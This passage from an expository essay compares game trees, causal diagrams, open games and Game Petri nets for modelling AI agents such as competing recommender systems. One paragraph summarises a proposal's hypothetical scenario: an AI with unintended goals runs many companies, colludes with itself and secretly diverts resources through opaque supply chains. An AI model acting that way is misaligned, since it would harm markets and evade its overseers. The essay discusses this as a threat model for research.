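| It must give both platforms the same answer, and maximises the clicks of one of them | copy one move to both decisions | both neutral |
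| It knows which platform is asking and maximises that platform's clicks, taking the other's posts as given | keep two players | both polarising |

A modeller therefore has to know how the developer trained the system and what the system can detect about each request. A contract showing that both platforms use the same supplier is not enough.

Neutral posts are better for users in this example, but users are not players, and the merged agent's objective does not include them. The same payoffs could describe two shops choosing between a high price and a low price. Competing shops would both charge the low price, while a shared model that maximised their total profit would charge the high one. Merging the agents would then harm customers, even though it protected users from polarising posts.

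### AI decision-makers in markets

CyberCat Institute's 2023 proposal is mainly about this kind of harm. It argues that AI undermines the individuality of economic agents, because companies that share a software supplier or a language model only seem to decide independently. The institute cites some evidence that a common supplier of simple pricing algorithms affects the market, but concedes that virtually nothing was known at the time about the effect of sharing a language model.

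The proposed simulations would run on the institute's engine, which lets a modeller change the algorithm behind one player without rebuilding the rest of the game. Most of its models use an optimiser based on random sampling, and another version calls a Q-learning program. The developers expected that a language model could easily be used instead. They chose economic decisions because harm from prices and orders is easier to reason about than harm from conversation.

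The proposal also describes hypothetical scenarios in which an AI system has a goal that its developers did not intend. If such a system made decisions for many companies, it could collude with itself. The institute thinks the most obvious result would be chaos, which would be very bad but recoverable. It thinks it would be much worse if the system slowly and secretly diverted resources to its own goal through supply chains too complex for anyone to inspect.

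The argument about individuality is sound, but it applies to any theory that starts with a list of players. Regrouping lets a modeller represent two companies' decisions as coming from one agent, but only evidence about the systems can show whether they do. The Q-learning pricing experiments show why this evidence matters, since algorithms that had trained together colluded, while those with separate training partners mostly did not.

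Separate AI systems can also depend on each other without sharing a model. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies players who choose programs to act for them, when each program has some information about the other. Open-source game theory is unrelated to open games. In the paper's experiments, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. In the recommender example, two such programs might each show neutral posts only if the other would do the same. A model of this case should treat them as two players, since their goals are separate, but it should also let each program's choice change when the other program changes. The experiments used toy programs, and the paper only predicts a similar effect in advanced language models.

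A limited search in December 2026 found no later study that uses open games to analyse a language model or a comparable AI system. No post title in the Cybercat Institute's game theory archive mentions results from the proposal. The closest later work is the reinforcement learning theory of Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, which uses related mathematics for single agents. For simplicity, they assume that an agent has the same actions available in every state, but they note that actions often depend on the state. Modelling a recommender that can show only posts from accounts a user follows would require the more general theory of dependent optics, which they describe as only partially understood.

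Research on groups of language models still uses the concepts of classical game theory. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of the field by players, strategies, payoffs and information.

### The three formalisms compared

| Question | Game tree | Causal influence diagram or causal game | Open game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the modeller specify? | an order of moves, what players can tell apart, and payoffs at every tip | a causal graph, plus probabilities and payoffs to calculate behaviour | components and their connections, each player's goal, and a context |
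| Can incentives be read without payoffs? | no | partly: with one decision, the graph can rule incentives out | no general test |
| Does it define interventions and counterfactuals? | some, with limits set by the order of events | yes, though counterfactuals need the structural version | no, but the modeller can exchange a component and recalculate |
| Can parts be reused? | a modeller can copy a subtree, but there is no general rule for joining games | a method exists for models with one agent | yes, if the connecting wires match |
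| Which equilibria result? | Nash, subgame perfect and many others | Nash and subgame perfect, which is sometimes stricter than in a tree | Nash by default, and subgame perfect with additional operators |
| Who counts as an agent? | the player named at each decision | the owner of each decision and utility node | each decision in the original version, or any group of decisions in the version with agency |
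| What software exists? | Gambit | PyCID, a Python library | Open Game Engine, in Haskell |

The best choice of formalism also depends on the problem's structure. Hammond and colleagues note that a causal game never has to be larger than the equivalent game tree and can be exponentially smaller. Game trees remain the best-studied option for unusual kinds of equilibrium.

### Translating between the diagrams

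String diagrams and influence diagrams both show how information moves between decisions, so a formal translation between them seems possible. Hedges noticed the similarity in *String diagrams for game theory* (2015) but left the precise relationship to later work. The December 2026 search found no direct translation between influence diagrams and open games.

Two existing results can be combined to translate causal games without chance into open games indirectly. Hammond and colleagues turn a causal game into a game tree with corresponding Nash equilibria, and Capucci and colleagues turn that tree into an open game with agency. For the two competing platforms, the first step makes one platform move first and hides its choice from the other. The second step gives the later platform a separate decision at each of its two positions in the tree, which makes eight profiles. A cloning lens then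 forces it to make the same choice at both positions, leaving the original four profiles and the same pure equilibrium. Placing the two decisions side by side from the start would be simpler.

This route is also incomplete. The trees that Capucci and colleagues translate have no chance events, and the separate translation for Bayesian open games covers only trees of a restricted shape. More importantly, the route preserves equilibria but loses the causal graph. Hammond and colleagues point out that a tree often shows the dependencies between variables only in its probabilities and payoffs. The test for an instrumental control incentive depends on the causal graph's arrows, so the modeller would have to apply the test before translating.

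Other researchers have approached the problem through causal models. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) shows that causal graphs correspond exactly to one class of string diagrams, in which boxes stand for causal mechanisms and wires can split to carry copies of a value. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats a causal model as a structure-preserving map from the category of a graph to another category, and its framework includes interventions. Connecting this work to open games would still require adding decisions, goals and the backward wires that carry payoffs.

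The correspondence also weakens an older argument for open games. In *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory*, Hedges, Shprits and colleagues wrote that string diagrams are algebraic expressions, whereas game trees and influence diagrams are only pictures of underlying mathematics. But at least causal graphs can now serve as algebraic expressions too.

### The case that open games add little

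One objection is that open games only restate what game theorists already knew. Once a modeller has filled in every payoff, the open game represents a classical game, as *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) notes, and the usual equilibrium condition determines its solutions. Ghani and colleagues proved their theorems to establish this agreement. For the competing platforms, a four-cell table gives the answer immediately. The open game gives the same answer but needs two decisions, a payoff function, a counit and the rules for calculating contexts.

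Supporters can reply that a method would be wrong if it changed the equilibria, and that the benefit comes before the game is complete. The same open game represented the recommender's decision under the actual reward, the predicted reward, competition and the regulator's charge, whereas in a game tree the modeller has to write new payoffs at the tips each time.

An ordinary computer program can also calculate new payoffs when its inputs change. CyberCat Institute argues that economists usually write a model in mathematics first and then convert it into code, which is slow and introduces errors that are hard to find. In its engine, the code is the model. This is an advantage if the mathematical version would otherwise need separate maintenance, but it matters less to a programmer who would have started with code anyway.

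Another complaint is that the modeller supplies all the important information. In the first example, the recommender switched to neutral posts because the payoff for polarising posts fell from 7 to 4, and both numbers came from outside the theory. In the shared-model example, the modeller had to decide that the merged agent would maximise the sum. The causal diagram, by contrast, showed a possible incentive problem before anyone had estimated clicks.

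That contrast is fair for one recommender, but any method needs payoffs to predict what several agents will do. The causal graph also needed numbers to show that the incentive was real. Its arrows alone could not have shown that competition would make both platforms polarise, because games with the same graph can have different equilibria. For example, raising the penalty for polarising posts from 1 click to 3 changes no arrows, but it moves the equilibrium from both platforms polarising to both staying neutral.

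The disagreement is then about scale. Hedges, Shprits and colleagues conceded in 2016 that their theory looks needlessly complex for small games, but they expected it to be useful for the economic equivalent of software with tens of millions of lines of code. The blockchain and cake-cutting checks have three players each, which is far from that size. Hedges blames a shortage of people and funding. That may explain why the models are still small, but it does not show that larger ones would succeed.

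For the recommender, the causal diagram is the most informative of the three because it identifies the path through opinions and measures how many clicks depend on it. For the two platforms, the payoff table is enough. An open game is worth the extra work when a modeller expects to rebuild a market model many times with different rewards, rivals and algorithms. Nobody has yet shown how large or changeable the market must be to justify that work.

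### Game Petri nets

Quanyan Zhu's *Game Petri Nets* uses another way of combining games and gets computational results from it. A Petri net is a diagram made of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. A transition can happen only when all the tokens it needs are present. In Zhu's version, tokens carry data and some places contain games. A game's outcome produces tokens that determine which games can start next, who takes part and what resources they have. One intended application is a pipeline of AI agents that delegate tasks, check each other's work and pass on results.

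The model separates rules that block an action from rules that make it less attractive. A guard blocks an action by setting a condition on the tokens that a transition needs. Suppose a guard requires a human reviewer's approval token before polarising posts can reach users. Without the token, the posts cannot reach users in this model, whatever the recommender's strategy. Changing the reward gives no such guarantee. If the reward is based on predicted clicks, polarising posts are worth 4 and neutral ones 5, so an exact maximiser avoids polarising posts, but a poorly trained recommender might still show them.

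Zhu proves the general result using a matrix that records how each transition changes the number of tokens. Calculations with this matrix can show that the system never reaches a given state under any strategy profile the rules allow. In an example about a computer intrusion, decoys reduce the attacker's expected gain, but only a guard makes it possible to prove that the attacker never reaches the target. Neither open games nor causal games come with guarantees of this kind.

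When only one game is active at a time, the method also simplifies the search for equilibria. The modeller adds the value of later games to the payoffs of the current one. Suppose polarising posts trigger a review that reduces the recommender's clicks by an average of 3. The value of these posts falls from 7 to 4, so the recommender prefers neutral posts, which are worth 5. A strategy profile that does not depend on past play is an equilibrium of the whole system exactly when it is an equilibrium of every local game with these adjusted payoffs.

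The adjustment resembles the payoff function k′ in the sequential composition of open games, but Zhu uses it to calculate equilibrium values, working backwards through groups of places that can lead to one another. The total computation is the sum of the computation for each group, whereas a single tree for the whole system grows multiplicatively with each stage. The paper cites an earlier study of a company network with 39 segments, in which a divided model of about 10⁴ tree nodes replaced a single tree of roughly 10²⁵. In the intrusion example, Zhu also adds a newly discovered phishing attack without solving the existing model again.

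Much of the underlying theory is old, as the paper acknowledges. The one-shot deviation principle links local and global equilibria, and the value calculations use classical results on stochastic games, in which play moves between states at random. The savings also depend on the order of play. If several games run at the same time and compete for the same resources, the guarantees about unreachable states still hold, but the theorem that reduces a global equilibrium to local ones does not apply.
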